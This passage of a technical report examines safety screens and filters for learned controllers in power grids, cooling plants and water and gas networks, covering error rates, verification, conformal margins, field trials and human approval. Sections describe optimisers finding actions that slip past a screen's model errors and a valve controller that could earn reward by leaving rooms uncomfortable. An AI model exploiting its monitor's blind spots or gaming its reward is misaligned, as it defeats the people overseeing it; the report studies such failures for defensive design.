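- φ(s, a) always keeps the system in Ω, whatever action a the policy proposes.
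- φ(s, a) = a if a already keeps the system in Ω.

The theorem has three parts. The system stays in Ω throughout training. A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind also converges with the filter in place. If the learned policy's expected reward is within ε of the best possible in the filtered environment, then the policy and filter together achieve an expected reward within ε of that of the best policy that never causes a failure.

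The third part follows from the two conditions. The filter leaves every safe policy unchanged, so the best safe policy is still available. The filter makes every other policy safe, so none can get more reward than the best safe policy. This holds whichever safe action the filter substitutes.

This is consistent with the findings on action aliasing. The theorem concerns what a policy achieves if training succeeds, not how long training takes, and aliasing can slow training down or stop it short.

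It also assumes that:

- every training episode starts inside Ω
- the system's dynamics and the rewards do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded
- a perfect filter exists, and the policy is used with the same filter after training

The first assumption often fails for corrective actions, because the grid is already outside its limits. The second is hard to meet in a grid that gains new lines and power plants, though designers can include predictable changes, such as the time of day, in the state. The third cannot be met in a large grid, because nobody can compute Ω exactly. A filter that is too lenient lets harmful actions through, while one that is too strict can still be safe but limits how good a policy can be learned.

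Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car that had to reach a goal or drive around a circle without hitting anything. One relied on a neural network's estimate of the safety value and allowed some collisions, though fewer than occurred with two standard methods without a filter. The other simulated a fallback manoeuvre before accepting each action. It allowed no collisions in five training runs on each task, and the policies performed at least as well as the unfiltered ones.

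The second filter worked because a car that has stopped is safe, so the simulation only had to show that the car could stop in time. A power grid cannot stop and wait, so a filter for corrective actions has to find an operating state that the grid can sustain and check that the controller can reach it before the next line trips.

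## How screens fail and how to measure their errors

A screen can err by accepting a harmful action (a missed violation) or rejecting a harmless one (a false rejection). Both errors usually happen because the screen's model differs from the real grid.

### Where wrong verdicts come from

Past disturbances provide examples of the main causes, although none of them involved a learned controller.

| Cause | Documented case |
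|---|---|
| Wrong limits or switch positions | In 2006, E.ON Netz's dispatchers did not use RWE's lower tripping current; in 2021, a Croatian grid model left out a busbar coupler |
| Measurement error | In 2019, four frozen readings misled a German controller for 44 hours |
| Forecast error | In 2021, the current through the Croatian coupler rose above its forecast |
| Physics missing from the model | In 2021, generators fell out of step, which a power flow cannot show |
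| Other devices that react to the action | In 2011, disconnecting generators in Mexico set off the Path 44 separation scheme |

Several of these causes combined on 8 January 2021, when continental Europe's grid split in two. ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 08 January 2021* (2021) traces the split to the Ernestinovo substation in Croatia, where a coupler joined two busbars. The Croatian operator, HOPS, had modelled the two busbars as a single node, so the automatic security analysis could not calculate the flow through the coupler or simulate its loss.

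HOPS's dispatchers could still study the coupler by hand. Its current set off several alarms between 12:00 and 14:00, but their simulations predicted no further overload, so they judged the situation stable. After 14:00 the flow rose above the forecasts. The dispatchers were discussing remedies when the coupler's own protection opened it at 14:04:25. The power moved to the substation's transformers, which tripped, and then to a line in Serbia, which also tripped. By then generators in south-eastern Europe were falling out of step with the rest of the grid, and relays opened lines from Romania to the Adriatic within 20 seconds, splitting the grid. Given a correct model, a screen that checked only thermal limits could have predicted the first overloads but not the split.

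Measurement errors can be hard to notice. On 9 January 2019, a telecommunication line between an Austrian and a German substation failed, according to ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations* (2019). The equipment sent a new reading only when the value changed, so the last readings for four cross-border lines remained and looked normal. The German operator TenneT's automatic controller used these readings to balance its area, and its calculation was wrong by up to 1,000 MW. The controller had a main and a backup value for each line, but both were copies of the same reading, so comparing them could not reveal the fault.

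Frequency across the continent stayed slightly low for 44 hours. On the second evening the error coincided with a routine dip at the change of the hour, and French equipment automatically cut about 1,700 MW of industrial demand. TenneT found the fault the next morning by comparing the controller's inputs with measurements from other locations. A screen that uses the same frozen readings would check every action against an outdated state of the grid.

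Other controllers can also undo an action that the screen judged correctly. Automatic generation control adjusts selected power stations to keep generation equal to demand. *Conformal Margins for Electrical Transmission Capacity Under Fixed Balancing Policies* (Balaraman, Srinivasan and Sundar, 2026) points out that this control does not enforce line limits, so it can create or worsen an overload. In the paper's tests on a 73-bus grid, forecast errors and the balancing that followed pushed lines up to 15% over their limits.

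In the three-path example, after the controller moves 110 MW from A to B and one path fails, each remaining path carries 95 MW, exactly L4's limit. If demand at B then rises by 10 MW and the automatic control covers it from A, L4 carries 100 MW and is overloaded again.

### Four measures

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Missed-violation rate | Harmful actions accepted, divided by all harmful actions proposed |
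| False-rejection rate | Harmless actions rejected, divided by all harmless actions proposed |
| Veto rate | Actions rejected, divided by all actions proposed |
| Decision time | Time from the proposal to the verdict |

Suppose a controller proposes 10,000 actions, of which 200 are harmful. The screen catches 99% of the harmful ones and accepts 95% of the harmless ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
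|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2 | 198 | 200 |
| Harmless | 9,310 | 490 | 9,800 |
| Total | 9,312 | 688 | 10,000 |

One in 50 proposed actions is harmful. With a missed-violation rate of 1% and a false-rejection rate of 5%, only 1 in 4,656 accepted actions is harmful. But 71% of the rejected actions are harmless, because 49 of every 50 proposals are harmless.

The risk among accepted actions also depends on how often the controller proposes harmful ones. If 2,000 of the 10,000 proposals were harmful, the same screen would let through 20 of them, or 1 in 381 accepted actions. A controller may well propose more harmful actions in an emergency, when the screen's model is also likely to be least accurate.

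The veto rate, 6.9% in this example, is the easiest measure to collect because it doesn't require knowing which actions were harmful. It is a poor measure of quality for the same reason. A screen that rejected 688 actions at random would have the same veto rate and let through about 186 harmful actions. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* treats a high number of vetoes as a sign of a poor policy, but an overcautious screen could also cause many vetoes.

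Engineers can measure both error rates by running a more accurate model on a random sample of actions, as suggested for a DC stage, but the sample has to include both accepted and rejected actions. Operating records are not enough, because they don't show what a rejected action would have done, and an accepted action that leaves the grid insecure looks fine unless the relevant failure happens.

Decision time matters because a correct decision is useless after the line has tripped. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) reports times of about 12 milliseconds per AC power flow and 3 seconds to simulate 268 line failures on a 300-bus test grid. That is fast enough for a decision every five minutes. Engineers should record the longest decision times as well as the average, because the equations often take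 longest to solve when the grid is under stress.

### When the controller finds the screen's mistakes

The figure of 1 in 4,656 applies if the controller is no more likely to carry out the two missed actions than any other accepted action, but an optimiser may be more likely to choose them. Suppose the 10,000 actions are all options for one decision, and the controller chooses the accepted action with the lowest predicted loading. The harmless actions have predicted loadings of 75% to 98%. The two harmful ones would load a line to 110%, but the model wrongly predicts 70%, so the controller is certain to choose one of them.

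Small random errors can have the same effect if there are enough candidates. Suppose every candidate would load some line to 101%, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A screen with a cut-off of 94% accepts a candidate only if the model's prediction is at least 7 points too low, which happens for about one candidate in 4,300. If the controller proposes one action, the screen will almost certainly reject it. If the controller searches 10,000 candidates, there is a 90% chance that at least one passes.

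In practice, errors are rarely independent, because similar actions tend to have similar errors. This leaves fewer separate chances for a harmful action to pass, but it also means that a whole group of similar harmful actions can pass together. Training a controller on the screen's model has the same effect as searching over actions.

Engineers should therefore measure the missed-violation rate on the actions the controller finally chooses, using a model it could not optimise against. AC checks rejected topologies that ToOp had selected by their DC scores, which shows how much a second model can reveal.

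A controller can also make a screen less reliable without searching for the screen's mistakes. Manoharan compared two ways of dispatching generators on a heavily loaded version of the 300-bus grid. One scaled all generators in proportion, to represent past practice. The other minimised cost and ignored possible line failures. Under the cheaper dispatch, the share of simulated line failures that caused an overload rose from 30% to 61%. Manoharan had used data from the first dispatch to set a screening threshold, aiming for at most 15% of the skipped failures to cause overloads. Under the second dispatch, 16.6% of them did. The breach was small, and the controller was an ordinary optimiser, not a learned one, but the test shows that past data can become misleading as soon as a new controller takes over.

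### What a clean test proves

If a system fails in a fraction p of episodes, the chance that it survives n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate consistent with a clean test, at 95% confidence, is the p for which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 20 this is 14%. The stress test in the shielding study had 20 episodes, so even the controller that survived all of them could have a failure rate that high.

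| Episodes without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

With one failure, engineers need about 4,700 episodes instead of 3,000 to support a rate of 0.1%.

Counting decisions instead of episodes doesn't solve the problem. Twenty episodes of 200 steps contain 4,000 decisions, but consecutive decisions are made under nearly the same grid conditions, so they aren't independent. The 73-bus tests by Balaraman and colleagues have a similar limitation. In those tests, an adjusted schedule kept every line within its limits in 131 of 132 cases. If the cases were independent, the failure rate could be as high as 3.5%. But they come from only 11 days, with 12 cases from a single hour of each day, so the uncertainty is larger.

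A clean test also applies only to the conditions the engineers sampled. If none of the 3,000 episodes contains a particular pair of outages, the test provides no evidence about that pair. If the engineers later change the controller or the screen, they need to test again.

### Looking for failures on purpose

*Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers* (2022) found that standard evaluation is very inefficient at detecting rare failures. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes three tasks: finding a failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how often failures occur.

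The simplest way to find a failure is a stress test, in which engineers choose difficult conditions. Peter and Korkali (2024), in *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, raised the load on a 14-substation grid by 25%, removed one to five lines at the start, and added an opponent that attacked at every step. The opponent follows a fixed rule that disconnects heavily loaded lines, and it does not learn. The controller has two trained policies, one for ordinary conditions and another for when a line approaches its limit.

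| Lines out at the start | Average steps survived with the controller, out of 100 | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.10 | 70.20 |
| 2 | 98.97 | 37.45 |
| 3 | 99.05 | 15.28 |
| 4 | 99.13 | 4.56 |
| 5 | 99.11 | 0.93 |

The controller clearly helped in these tests, but it survived longer with five lines out than with one, even though losing more lines should leave it fewer options. Peter and Korkali describe the performance as consistent and do not explain the increase. The opponent may have been less damaging in practice than one would expect from its rule.

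In *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020) of RTE used an opponent that followed a fixed rule to attack agents from a Learning to Run a Power Network contest. Some of the agents that had trained under attack took preventive action. A fixed rule can find only the weaknesses that its designers thought of. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) instead trained the adversary by reinforcement learning. The adversary needed no access to the grid controller's inner workings, and training against it produced a more robust controller. *Quantum-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Security Assessment* (2025) limits how many lines its opponent can attack and sets a minimum interval between attacks. These limits matter because an opponent that can cut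 every line will defeat any controller.

An adversary may find failures that would almost never happen. Lee and Mengshoel (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, avoid this by searching for the most likely route to a failure. In simplified form, the search solves

maximise Σₜ log p(dₜ), subject to the system failing

where p(dₜ) is the probability of the disturbance at step t. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the search prefers a series of ordinary events to one freak event. They used reinforcement learning for the search and tested it on a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. A second version looks for cases in which one system fails and another does not. Engineers could use that version to find actions that a fast screen accepts and a full AC calculation rejects.

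Finding a failure doesn't show how often it happens. Importance sampling estimates the failure rate by making rare disturbances more common in the test and then correcting for the change. If p(d) is the real probability of disturbance d and q(d) is its probability in the test, each failure caused by d counts as p(d)/q(d) failures.

Suppose a certain line fails in 1 in 1,000 real episodes, and the engineers make it fail in half of their 1,000 test episodes. Each collapse after that line failure counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a collapse. If there are 30 such collapses and no others, the estimated collapse rate is 30 × 0.002/1,000, or 6 in 100,000. Ordinary testing would need about 17,000 episodes on average to see one collapse.

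The method depends on knowing p(d). It can also make the estimate look more precise than it is if the engineers concentrate on the wrong disturbance. In this example, one collapse without the line failure would count as about 2, as much as 1,000 collapses with it.

### Proving a property of a neural network

Verification covers every input in a region instead of a sample. *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* (2025) gives a standard form. Let f be the network, C the region of inputs, and c a set of weights that picks out the quantity of interest, such as a line's spare capacity. The worst case is

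y* = min cᵀf(x) over all x in C

and the property holds everywhere in the region if y* > γ, where γ is the required minimum.

Many networks consist of neurons that output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of their inputs. An exact calculation of y* can represent each neuron with a yes-or-no variable for whether z is positive. *E-Globe* (2026) notes that such calculations scale poorly to large networks. Most verifiers therefore calculate a guaranteed lower bound on y*. A bound above γ proves the property, but the property may still hold if the bound is γ or lower.

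For example, suppose a network's output is 90 + h₁ − h₂, where h₁ and h₂ both equal max(0, d) and d is between 0 and 10. The output is always 90. A simple verifier that bounds h₁ and h₂ separately finds only that the output is between 80 and 100, so it can't prove that the output stays within a limit of 95. If it splits the range of d at 5, it gets bounds of 85 to 95 for each half, which proves the limit holds. Repeatedly splitting the input region like this is called branch and bound, and it can take a very long time when there are many neurons and inputs.

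*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) verified neural networks for grids of 57 to 793 buses. Given the demand at each bus, these networks predict every voltage under the cheapest acceptable dispatch. The verification covered every combination of loads between 60% and 100% of their nominal values. The researchers also used fast bounds during training to penalise large possible violations. The table shows the results for the networks trained this way, with voltage violations as a percentage of nominal voltage.

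| Grid | Largest voltage violation in 5,000 tests | Proved upper bound | Line overloads ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0% | 13% | Yes |
| 118 buses | 2% | 38% | No |
| 300 buses | 8% | 37% | No |
| 793 buses | 5% | 35% | No |

Giraud and colleagues say they verified all operating constraints, by which they mean that they proved a limit on how far each constraint could be violated. They did not prove that the networks obey the constraints. On the 793-bus grid, the worst possible violation is between 5% and 35% of nominal voltage, and the verifier's time limit may explain part of that gap. A 35% violation would be far too large for a grid operator to accept. Without the special training, the proven limit for that grid was 53 times nominal voltage, which is too loose to be useful.

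For larger systems, researchers often return to sampling. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) used empirical checks for medium-sized and large grids because the computation needed for formal verification rises steeply with size.

Even a complete proof applies only to the grid its equations describe. If the model leaves out a busbar coupler, as HOPS's did, the proof covers a grid without that coupler. The proof also assumes fixed connections, so a controller that opens a line needs a new proof for the new topology. The networks that Giraud and colleagues verified choose a dispatch and do no switching.

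Their method also introduces error because the predicted voltages imply a demand at each bus that may differ from the demand the network received as input. On the 793-bus grid, the average difference at individual loads was about 15% for active power and 28% for reactive power. The proof therefore covers the predicted voltages, but the real grid would settle at somewhat different ones.

### Margins for model error

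If engineers know that a model's loadings are never more than 4 percentage points too low, a screen can require a predicted loading of 96% or less. Usually nobody knows the largest possible error. Conformal prediction, already mentioned as a way to correct learned safety values, sets the margin from past errors without assuming that they follow any particular distribution:

1. Collect n past cases that played no part in building the model, and calculate how far the true loading exceeded the prediction in each.
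2. Put the errors in order from smallest to largest.
3. Use the k-th as the margin, where k = (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, and ε is the acceptable chance that the next error is larger.

With 120 past cases and ε = 5%, k is 115, so the margin is the sixth-largest error. If the next case comes from the same conditions as the past cases, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 121. Counting from the smallest, the chance that it ranks 115th or lower, and so falls within the margin, is 115/121, or just over 95%. For ε = 0.1%, engineers need at least 999 past cases, because with fewer, k exceeds the number of cases and no observed error is large enough to serve as the margin.

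Balaraman and colleagues used this method to adjust generation schedules before the forecast errors were known. Their margins allow for both the errors and the automatic balancing that follows. They tested margins set separately for each line and margins set jointly, which were meant to hold on all 120 lines at once. With a target of 90%, the separate margins all held at once in 5.3% of the test cases and the joint margins in 87.1%. However, the joint margins were so wide on some lines that there might be no acceptable schedule.

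The researchers therefore used the separate margins and still kept all lines within their limits in 131 of 132 cases. Most lines had spare capacity, so an error larger than the margin rarely caused an overload. Operating costs rose by 1.46% on average and by 7.79% at most. These results come from a DC model and one sunny hour per day in July.

The margins stay valid when the schedule changes because, in this model, the forecast errors and the power stations' shares of the balancing do not depend on the schedule. The margins would not stay valid after a switching action, which changes how each error spreads over the lines, or if a power station reached its maximum output and could not provide its share.

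Changing conditions can void the guarantee. If new conditions could change the probability of any event by up to 4 percentage points, a margin with a 99% guarantee under the old conditions has only a 95% guarantee under the new ones. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) extends conformal prediction to allow for a shift of limited size, but engineers have to choose the limit in advance.

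*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that updating margins changes how controllers behave, which can change the distribution of errors used to set them. For example, a grid controller that trains with a new margin may learn to operate right at its edge, where past operators rarely ran the grid.

### Checking a random sample every time

Manoharan's method handles changing conditions by collecting new data at every decision. It applies to the N-1 part of a screen, which uses fast linear estimates to decide which line failures need a full AC calculation. The method runs the AC calculation on a random sample of failures, regardless of their estimates. It uses the results to find how many failures the screen can skip while keeping the share that would cause overloads below a chosen limit. It then runs the AC calculation on the rest.

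The guarantee holds even if the linear estimates are inaccurate, because poor estimates only make the method skip fewer failures. The table compares the method with simpler screens on a 1,354-bus grid under heavy load, with a budget of 15%.

| Method | Skipped failures that would cause overloads | Share of AC calculations run |
|---|---|---|
| Linear estimates | 33.5% | 1% |
| Linear estimates with a 10% margin | 33.6% | 1% |
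| Threshold set from past data | 67.1% | 0% |
| AC check of the worst-looking failures | 6.8% | 47% |
| Random sample at every decision | 1.1% | 47% |

The 10% margin made no difference because the linear estimates had large errors. In the most stressed conditions, they showed no overload for 97% of the failures that caused one. Checking the worst-looking failures worked fairly well, but only because Manoharan gave that method as many calculations as the sampling method had chosen.

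The sample size follows from the same formula as a clean test. If the sample contains no overloads, it needs at least

n = ln δ / ln(1 − α)

skippable failures, where α is the budget and δ the acceptable chance of being wrong. For a 15% budget at 90% confidence, n is 15. For a 1% budget it is 230, and on the 118-bus and 300-bus grids the method then had to check every failure. The guarantee covers only thermal limits, and it treats the AC model as correct.

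A budget of this kind is much weaker than the N-1 criterion, which allows no harmful failures. The difference matters most when few failures are harmful. Suppose only three of 1,749 possible line failures would cause an overload, and the linear estimates rank all three as safe. A random sample of 20% of the failures has about a 51% chance of missing all three, and the screen would then accept an action that leaves the grid insecure.

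## Screening in practice: cooling plants, water networks and grid control rooms

Learned controllers have run real cooling plants since 2018 without a person approving each action. Researchers have tested them on water and gas networks mainly in laboratories and simulations. Grid operators that use or test learned or optimised recommendations still leave the decision to their staff. Cooling is an easier place to start because a bad setting usually takes minutes to do harm and the old controller can still take over.

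### Google's data centres in 2018

Google and DeepMind began in 2016 with a system that recommended cooling settings, which data-centre staff checked and applied by hand. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that the staff found this took too much effort and supervision. The next version therefore applied the settings itself. Every five minutes it collected readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks in the cloud predicted how possible combinations of settings would affect temperature and energy use. It then sent the most efficient acceptable combination to the data centre. Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards:

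| Safeguard | What it did |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimate | Removed actions in which the system had low confidence |
| Two-layer verification | Checked the chosen action in the cloud against the operators' limits, then on site against the local control system's own limits |
| Constant communication | Kept the cloud software and the plant in contact |
| Continuous monitoring | Looked for breaches of the safety limits |
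| Automatic failover | Put the plant in a neutral state after a breach |
| Smooth transfer | Prevented sudden changes during a failover |
| Backup rules | Ran the plant by conventional rules whenever AI control ended |
| Human override | Let staff end AI control at any time and gave their commands priority |

The second check runs on separate equipment with separate limits, so it can stop a bad command from the cloud. It would not help if both checks relied on the same faulty sensor, as TenneT's main and backup readings did in 2019. Monitoring and failover respond only after a breach, which is reasonable when a server hall takes minutes to warm up, but a power line may trip before anyone can reverse the action.

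Google also restricted the system to a narrower operating range than the plant allowed, accepting smaller savings. The improvement in cooling efficiency over past performance still grew from 12% to about 30% in nine months. Gamble and Gao give no figures for breaches, rejected actions or failovers, so their account is better evidence of how to design safeguards than of how often these ones worked. Lu, Ryu and colleagues (2018) reported in *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* that another learned controller could safely regulate temperature and airflow on a server floor after a few hours of learning.

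### Trials in two commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a later, much better documented trial, in which DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane adapted the data-centre algorithm to two chiller plants. One served a university campus and the other a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes the learned controller chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and which machines to run. The existing rule-based controller applied them, and took over again if no available action was safe.

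The engineers and building managers wrote down 59 limits on the actions themselves and 24 on their results, such as temperatures and flow rates. Software can check the first kind directly, but the second kind requires a prediction. For each decision, the controller generated up to 100,000 actions that satisfied the 59 limits. A group of neural networks then predicted the results of each one. For an upper limit u, an action passed if

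μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the networks' average prediction, σ is the spread between their predictions, and α sets the level of caution. Suppose water must stay at or below 8 °C, and the networks predict a peak of 7.6 °C with a spread of 0.3 °C. The action passes with α = 1, because 7.6 + 0.3 is 7.9, and fails with α = 2.

Networks trained on the same data can all make the same error, and the spread between their predictions then gives no warning. In this project, the predictions of early models often did not depend on the proposed action. The old controller had kept many settings constant, so its records could not show the effect of changing them, and a model could fit those records well using only the state of the plant. A screen that uses such a model gives the same result for every action proposed in a given plant state.

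Luo and colleagues detected this by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling engineers expected. They corrected it partly by choosing the models' inputs more carefully. They also trained the models only on data from the learned controller's operation, although the old controller had produced about ten times as much.

The networks predicted 15 minutes ahead, which was too short for some decisions. A chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so the controller could turn one off only if the others would be enough for the next two hours. The engineers therefore wrote a fixed rule for the number of chillers running and left the other settings to the learned model.

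The limits also caused problems. Sometimes they conflicted and left no acceptable action, and sometimes they barred the learned controller from good actions that the old one took. The engineers relaxed some limits after discussing them with Trane. A building can run on its old rules while people resolve such a conflict, but a grid operator might discover one only during an emergency.

Each trial lasted three months, and the old and learned controllers ran the plant on alternate days. The learned controller used about 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use building. It stayed within the 24 limits about as often as the old controller, which also breached some of them. The trials are good evidence that the learned controller saved energy without many more breaches, but they do not show that it made the plants safer.

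### Learned cooling control in 2026

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still describes the Trane trials as two field experiments, not as a broad, lasting rollout. *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a newer system, a learned valve controller. Its designers gave it no reward for using less energy than the target, because it could have earned that reward by closing the valve and letting the rooms become uncomfortable. On some units, predictions based on past records also wrongly linked opening a valve with a hotter room. Opening a valve cools the room, but valves tend to be open when rooms are already hot.

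*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) points out that a neural network produces an answer even for a physically impossible state. By contrast, a power-flow program can fail to find a solution, which gives the screening check a reason to stop. According to the same review, correcting an action by projection does not guarantee that it is acceptable unless there is also a fallback.

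The review also shows that the safety of these systems is hard to compare. One study reports an effect on comfort of less than 0.5 °C, another reports temperatures within 1.2 °C of the target, and a third predicts that fewer than 10% of occupants would be dissatisfied.

### A water tank with conflicting limits

Ledesma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Control for Water Distribution Networks*, tested a learned pump controller and a separate screen on a laboratory model of the network in Bjerringbro, Denmark. A pumping station supplies customers and an elevated tank. A full tank protects the supply, but water that stays in it too long loses quality. The average age of the water is

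age = average volume stored / average inflow

so a tank that holds 300 cubic metres on average and receives 150 a day contains water that is about two days old. Storing less water makes it fresher but leaves a smaller reserve. The controller's reward covered the tank level and smooth pumping. It did not cover water age, which was left to the screen.

The screen predicted the tank level one step ahead and accepted an action if the prediction, with a margin for error, was within the limits. It also required a minimum daily turnover, the share of the tank's water replaced each day. If an action failed, the screen searched for a pump flow close to the proposed one that met the limits and moved turnover towards its target.

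In the main test, Ledesma deliberately gave the screen a poor model, which assumed a tank 0.4 times its true size and half the true demand. Gaussian process regression, a statistical method, learned to correct the model and estimated the uncertainty of each correction. For the first few hours the uncertainty was large, and the screen often intervened while the tank's water level was still far from its limits. After about six hours the learned controller made most of the control decisions, and the screen intervened mainly to keep the water fresh.

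If the margin for error exceeds half the permitted range of tank levels, no level can satisfy it, so the software sets the margin to zero. The screen therefore stops allowing for error when its model is least certain. If the screen finds no action that meets all the limits on level and turnover, it can choose one that exceeds them, at a penalty. This ensures that the pump always receives an instruction, but the instruction may be unsafe. In another test, without the learned correction, the level moved back and forth around its limits during the first five hours.

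Ledesma presents these results as graphs over time. A larger study, *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Pump Sustainability in Real-World Water Distribution Networks* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), is more useful for counts of violations, although it builds its limits into the reward and has no separate screen. The study used four years of data from a utility with six tanks, and its table covers 330 one-day cases. Autodesk Research's *Revolutionizing Water Management* identifies the utility as Anglian.

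| Control | Tank-level violations | Cost compared with past operation |
|---|---|---|
| Past operation | 9,493 | |
| Learned, rewarded for tank levels only | 661 | 1.1% higher |
| Learned, rewarded for tank levels and low cost | 1,192 | 0.2% lower |

Adding cost to the reward increased violations by 80%. In a separate set of 40 cases, limiting the controller to one change of settings every two hours raised violations from 239 to 471. The comparison with past operation is less reliable because the learned controllers ran in a simulator that was also learned from data and had errors. In *Neuro-Symbolic Pump Scheduling*, adding a rule-based agent to a learned controller considerably reduced violations in preliminary tests, with a modest increase in cost.

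### What storage changes

Water storage gives operators more time. The utility in *The Pump Scheduling Problem* (2022) has two tanks with a combined volume of 16,000 cubic metres and a maximum level of 10 metres, so their combined area is 1,600 square metres. If outflow exceeds inflow by 400 cubic metres an hour, the level falls by 25 centimetres an hour. Falling from 5 metres to the 3 metres that the utility keeps for emergencies would take eight hours, which is enough time to repeat the check many times and call an engineer.

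But storage can also delay the effects of a mistake until it is too late to correct. This utility fills its tanks before the daily peak in demand, then lets the level fall so that the water is renewed. Suppose demand at the peak exceeds the capacity of all the pumps by 500 cubic metres an hour for four hours. The level will fall by 1.25 metres, so it must be at least 4.25 metres when the peak begins to stay at or above 3 metres. At 4 metres the tanks pass a check that looks one step ahead, even though the level will fall to 2.75 metres with every pump running. A screen for tank levels should therefore look ahead to the end of the next peak. Pressure in the pipes changes soon after a pump or valve does, so it needs an immediate check as well.

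Adebiyi, Ferrando and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Control of Dynamic Gas Networks Using Gaussian Processes with Chance-Constraint Reformulation*, trained a model to predict the smallest pressure margin anywhere in a simulated gas network with three compressors. The model passed tests of its accuracy and uncertainty estimates on 4,490 new cases. An optimiser then searched for the lowest-energy compressor settings for which the model predicted at most a 1% chance of pressure falling below the minimum. In fact, pressure fell below the minimum under 71% of the chosen settings.

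The optimiser had found settings where the learned model overestimated the margin, the danger the previous section described for learned controllers. The researchers corrected this by checking the chosen settings with a full physical model and adding the results to the learned model's data. After several rounds, violations under steady conditions were within every tolerance they tested. For schedules that varied over a day, they also had to adjust the safety margin using past errors.

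### Who approves an action on the grid

PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people in the eastern United States, does not plan to let AI operate it. PJM's chief strategy officer, Khan, writes in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (2026) that "the discretion of the operator is more important than ever". Khan gives the most detail on AI in planning, where software from Google's Tapestry project helps staff review applications to connect new power plants. The US Department of Energy is also funding tools to support operators in real time, according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026).

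Planners at the two European operators trying out ToOp, Elia Group's topology search, choose between simple and more elaborate proposals and decide whether to use any.

*Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype from the Austrian company enliteAI that assists grid operators in real time. It was tested on a simulated grid with 118 substations. When the software predicts an overload, it gives the operator a ranked list of actions in less than three seconds. The operator can see how much each action would relieve the overload and whether the grid would remain N-1 secure, and can test an action in a power-flow simulation before confirming it.

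Operators would also benefit from seeing what happens if the forecast is wrong. Fuxjäger and colleagues made switching plans for one forecast and then changed the wind output, either by 10% everywhere or by 25% in opposite directions in the east and west. More than 75% of the actions still worked better than doing nothing, but a few made the overloads much worse. The prototype did not include this test, although the researchers were considering adding one.

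The time available for a person to review an action varies enormously:

| Situation | Time for a person |
|---|---|
| ToOp, planning in Germany | About 30 minutes, after 15 minutes of computing |
| ToOp, planning in Belgium | Less than 15 minutes, after 15 minutes of computing |
| enliteAI prototype | From a few minutes to several hours |
| E.ON Netz, 2006 | About 2 minutes from RWE's call to the switching action |
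| Spain, 2025 | 57 seconds from the start of the voltage rise to the first large trip |
| California, 2011 | 23 seconds from the El Centro scheme's action to the separation of San Diego |

The case for human approval is strongest in the first three situations. Dispatchers may know things missing from the model, such as a repair crew on site or a warning from a neighbouring operator. A named person is also accountable for the decision. Even operators who work on learned control have doubts about it. Marchesini and colleagues, whose team includes staff of grid operators in France, Germany and Britain, say existing methods struggle with the physical limits of real systems.

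Human approval would add little protection in the last three situations. A recommendation on a screen would not have given E.ON Netz's hurried dispatchers more time to think. When events unfold in seconds, people have to approve the automatic response beforehand.

Human review also becomes harder as the software improves. In the previous section's example, one in 4,656 accepted actions was harmful, so a dispatcher who receives ten recommendations a day would see a harmful one about every 15 months. If the dispatcher's display uses the same model that screened the actions, the harmful one will look as good as the rest. Reviewers can add more protection if they also see live measurements, a second model's prediction and the neighbours' relay settings. Reviewing also takes effort, which was the reason Google's staff gave for wanting to stop approving cooling settings by hand.

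### Protection relays as the last defence

When nobody corrects an overload or fault in time, protection relays disconnect the equipment. A relay measures current and voltage at one location and opens a circuit breaker when they cross a set threshold. It needs no forecast and no model of the whole grid, so it can still work when the controller, screen and operator have all failed. Disconnection can save equipment that would take much longer to replace than a blackout lasts. A new large transformer, for example, can take more than a year to arrive.

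However, a relay has no information about what its action will do elsewhere. Disconnecting a line shifts its power flow to other lines, as in 2006, and disconnecting power plants raised the voltage further in Spain in 2025. Distance relays can also trip a line that has no fault. They divide voltage by current because a short circuit makes this ratio very low, but a heavy load at low voltage lowers it too.

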